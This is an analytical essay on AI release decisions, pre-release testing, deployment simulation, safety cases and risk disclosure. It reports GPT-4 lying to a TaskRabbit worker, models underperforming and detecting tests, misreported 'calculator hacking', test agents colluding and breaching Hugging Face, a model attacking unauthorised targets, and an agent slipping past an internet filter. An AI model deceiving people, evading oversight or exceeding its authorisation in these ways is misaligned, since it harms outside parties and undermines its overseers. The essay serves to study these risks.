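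To study this, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and how OpenAI sold access, would affect measurable signs of a race. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. On publicity, it said it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet may not help much when a new capability is easy for anyone to try.

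The forecast didn't oblige OpenAI to wait. The company had asked about only one effect of delay, and people who found GPT-4 useful would have lost half a year of it. But a developer that commissions a forecast should say beforehand what answer would change its plans. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the forecast influenced the decision. Nobody can check this forecast now, because although competition intensified after March 2023, no one knows how much less it would have intensified after a September launch.

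OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources. ARC found it ineffective at this. However, ARC tested only early versions and could not train them further for the task. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at some of the things that had held the earlier ones back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to repeat its experiments on the final model before anyone could reach a reliable judgement, but it released the model without those repeat experiments.

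In one of ARC's tests, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The harm was trivial, but the worker had not agreed to take part in a safety test.

### Why good test results can mislead

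Testing has since become much more extensive, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. They give three main causes.

Many tests measure the wrong thing. A model can often get a multiple-choice question right through a shortcut that would not help it with the real problem. Models can also score below their actual ability, as some have in experiments, and testers would then miss dangerous abilities.

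Even a model that scores well on tests may be unreliable in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

Finally, testers can't think of everything people will try. Some models that refused a harmful request answered it when someone rephrased it in the past tense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

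Another growing difficulty is that models can more often tell a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. During training, a language model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, and its developer may not know that it has.

### Simulating a launch

OpenAI's researchers have tried to make pre-release tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes testing a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier one, with identifying details removed. For example, a user might have asked the earlier model for help with a tax form and, after several exchanges, asked which box to fill in. The researchers keep the conversation through that last question, discard the rest,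 and have the new model write the reply.

The researchers do this for a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit first searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Then another AI model grades each reply for known kinds, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about what the model being tested has done. If 20 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, the researchers forecast the same rate in real use. After release, they grade real conversations the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

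Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models released between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, their pre-release simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual method is to test each model on prompts that made earlier ones misbehave. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the usual method 54%, little better than chance.

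The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive, though usually within a factor of two to five. The table compares their accuracy for GPT-5.4 with that of two simpler methods.

| Rival method | Kinds of misbehaviour compared | Simulation was closer for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that had caused trouble before | 9 | 6 |
| Assuming nothing would change | 20 | 11 |
| Assuming nothing would change, where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |

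On the study's main measure, the simulation did no better overall than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. Political forecasters have also struggled to beat simple rules. The simulation is much more useful when something changes, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the software they used for the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly.

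The researchers scored no forecast that was final before the model's release. For three of the models, they calculated afterwards what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results, but they had already changed the method since the model's release. They also work for OpenAI and used one of its models to grade the others. These problems don't make the results wrong, and publishing a 21-fold error is a good sign, but a forecast that OpenAI published before a launch would be more convincing.

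### What a simulation cannot foresee

A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing even one example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, that failure will happen about 100 times. The vaccine trial missed myocarditis for the same reason, and the problem matters more for AI because one rare failure could harm many people besides the user.

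Old conversations also reflect only what people asked of the old model. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will use it in ways the sample doesn't include. The method is therefore least informative about new abilities, which are the ones that make a release worrying. It could also miss strategic misbehaviour, because the grader often has to read the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

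The researchers also grade one reply at a time, so they can miss harm that develops over many replies. A pupil might gradually stop learning to write even if every reply to their questions is accurate and polite.

The simulation largely avoids the Volkswagen problem. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations that way, and a similar share of simulated ones.

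Models that act as agents are harder to simulate, because they run programs, edit files and send requests to other computers. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate those computers' responses. When they gave it enough background, a third model could no longer tell the simulated work sessions from real ones. They did not run the new model on live systems because the harms they were trying to forecast could then occur during the evaluation.

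### A test that did the harm

Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, the month the paper appeared. Agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to share. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

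In an independent investigation published in August, the testing organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI could hardly have predicted the message board, but it could have foreseen the general kind of harm. The test was meant to measure hacking, and Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that models were increasingly finding loopholes in their evaluations. A careful developer would have asked what a skilled hacker might do to learn the scoring rules. OpenAI had thought about containment, but its measures failed.

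The number of agents also changes what counts as a low risk. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to break out. A tester who ran one agent ten times would probably see nothing wrong. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 0.70

These figures are invented, and the real agents could recruit one another, so they were not independent. A test on a single agent could not have shown how 1,200 of them would behave together.

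OpenAI needs to test its models for hacking ability to know what it is releasing. But this test needed its own justification, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and stood to gain nothing in particular from the results. Van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment apply to a test like this as much as to a product. The test failed at least two of them, since OpenAI did not contain the risk or notice the harm in time. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations, during tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

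### Two models, two decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until its safeguards and security meet the standard for that level.

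On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, warranted a Critical rating for hacking, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first for any model. Two days later it began releasing Astra, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability.

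OpenAI had a much better justification for releasing Astra than for releasing GPT-4. It had said in advance what a Critical rating would require, and it limited access to the dangerous ability. It can also withdraw Astra within hours because the model runs on computers it controls, whereas nobody could withdraw leaded petrol already in fuel tanks or a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion. The main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, while for vaccines the FDA set the standard and judged whether Pfizer had met it.

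Restricting access to Astra also protects people from its users more than from the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets it had not been told to attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks took place in a simulation, and the rate might be far lower with the safeguards on, but the case for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on those safeguards continuing to work. The institute published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, though OpenAI may have seen it sooner.

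On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users authorised in internal tests.

If the report is right, the tests found signs of danger before release, and OpenAI was willing to give up a product because of them. The decision is easy to defend in hypothetical retrospection. If the model would have been harmless, customers have lost some months of a better product, and if it would have attacked someone, they have lost nothing worth having. As with Johnston's warning about supersonic airliners, people can judge the decision only by the evidence behind it, and OpenAI hasn't made enough of its evidence public for them to do so.

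OpenAI's standard for release is also unclear. It released GPT-6 Astra, which attacked unauthorised targets in nearly a third of the institute's runs, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its authorisation in OpenAI's own tests. The different decisions may be justified, because the tests were different and one model may have responded better to safeguards. Without a published limit on how often a model may exceed its authorisation, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same rule to both models or became more cautious in September.

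### Is release still the right moment?

For products like leaded petrol and vaccines, it makes sense to require a justification before release, because they can do the public little harm before then. The exceptions are experiments that are themselves dangerous, like the first atomic test.

Advanced AI is becoming one of the exceptions. Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra does not delete the model or stop anyone at OpenAI from using it. An agent with internet access can do as much damage the week before a launch as the week after. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter meant to block internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Nobody was testing that model for release. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

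Company rules have been slow to reflect this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers models that the company has released to outsiders. It covers models used inside the company only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further, since a Critical rating is supposed to halt development. But a model must be tested before it can be rated, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

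Release is still the point at which a developer has most to justify about misuse and effects on society. Nobody outside OpenAI can use an unreleased model to write scam emails, and no pupil can become dependent on it. But the important moment for harm that a model does by its own actions comes earlier, when someone first gives a capable model tools and a connection to other computers.

### Safety cases for training

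In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a training run may continue. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. In Britain, offshore oil operators have had to produce them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

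The proposal reverses Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, under which sales continued until critics proved harm. Here, the run stops unless someone can make a convincing case that it is safe. The proposal doesn't settle what such a case would contain.

The main claim might be that the agents in this run cannot harm anyone outside the company. To support it, the developer would have to show that the agents have no route to outside computers, and that if they found one, staff would notice and stop them before they did much damage. A log with no escapes so far is weak evidence, for the same reason that six years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the next model. Better evidence would come from having skilled human hackers attack the containment from inside, and from timing how long staff take to react to a staged escape. The Hugging Face attack would have been a failure of both containment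 and staff response.

Unlike a finished product, a model in training keeps changing, so a safety case that describes it accurately may no longer fit a few days later. The developer has to predict how much more capable the model could become before the next review, or accept that the case expires after a certain amount of training. The case must also hold if the model recognises tests, so it can't rest mainly on the model's good behaviour in them. Containment that would hold even against a hostile agent is more reassuring, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the model is inclined to do.

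Some of the evidence would come from tests that are themselves dangerous. As with recombinant DNA, the developer could match the containment to the estimated risk, starting the tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet and allowing more access only as the results justified it. This would slow the work, and some abilities would be hard to measure on isolated computers.

The argument in a safety case can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders that the chance that an argument is flawed can matter far more than the calculated risk. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in a 2009 official review that the people who compiled the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as paperwork,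 and missed the danger that caused the crash.

An AI company under pressure to finish a training run would have at least as strong a motive to write that kind of document. The best protection is probably a reader who wants to find the mistake and has the authority to keep the run stopped. The embedded outside evaluators whom Anthropic has admitted, and whom OpenAI has promised to admit, could look for the mistake but so far have no power to keep a run stopped.

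### What companies tell investors

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, so it will not cover much of a model's effect on politics, the press or the job market. However, American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe, in public filings, the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable if the descriptions are misleading. These filings provide a dated record of the risks a company acknowledged before anything went wrong.

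Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared that record with what happened later. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after, and in half of these cases it had never disclosed that type of risk.

Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of news. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of failure in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of harm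 before or after the incident.

Only 1% of incidents led companies to revise what they had written in a way that referred to the product or harm involved, and companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. However, the share of incidents involving a type of risk that a company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though for harms to society it has stayed close to 100%.

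Companies may have foreseen harms they did not disclose. The law requires them to disclose what might cost their investors money, and a company could know that its product damages the press without expecting to lose money over it. Disclosure does not show careful foresight either. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned its general type, and a company can warn that AI may produce inaccurate results without doing any analysis. The study used AI models to classify the incidents and filings, though their labels agreed well with a human's on samples of each.

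It also left out companies that had not sold shares to the public, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private during the study, but it has since sold shares to the public and will have to describe its material risks as other listed companies do. Its disclosures should provide a clearer record of how its models might fail. On present evidence, they will include little about harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, unless regulators require companies to report such harm or impose fines large enough to matter to investors.
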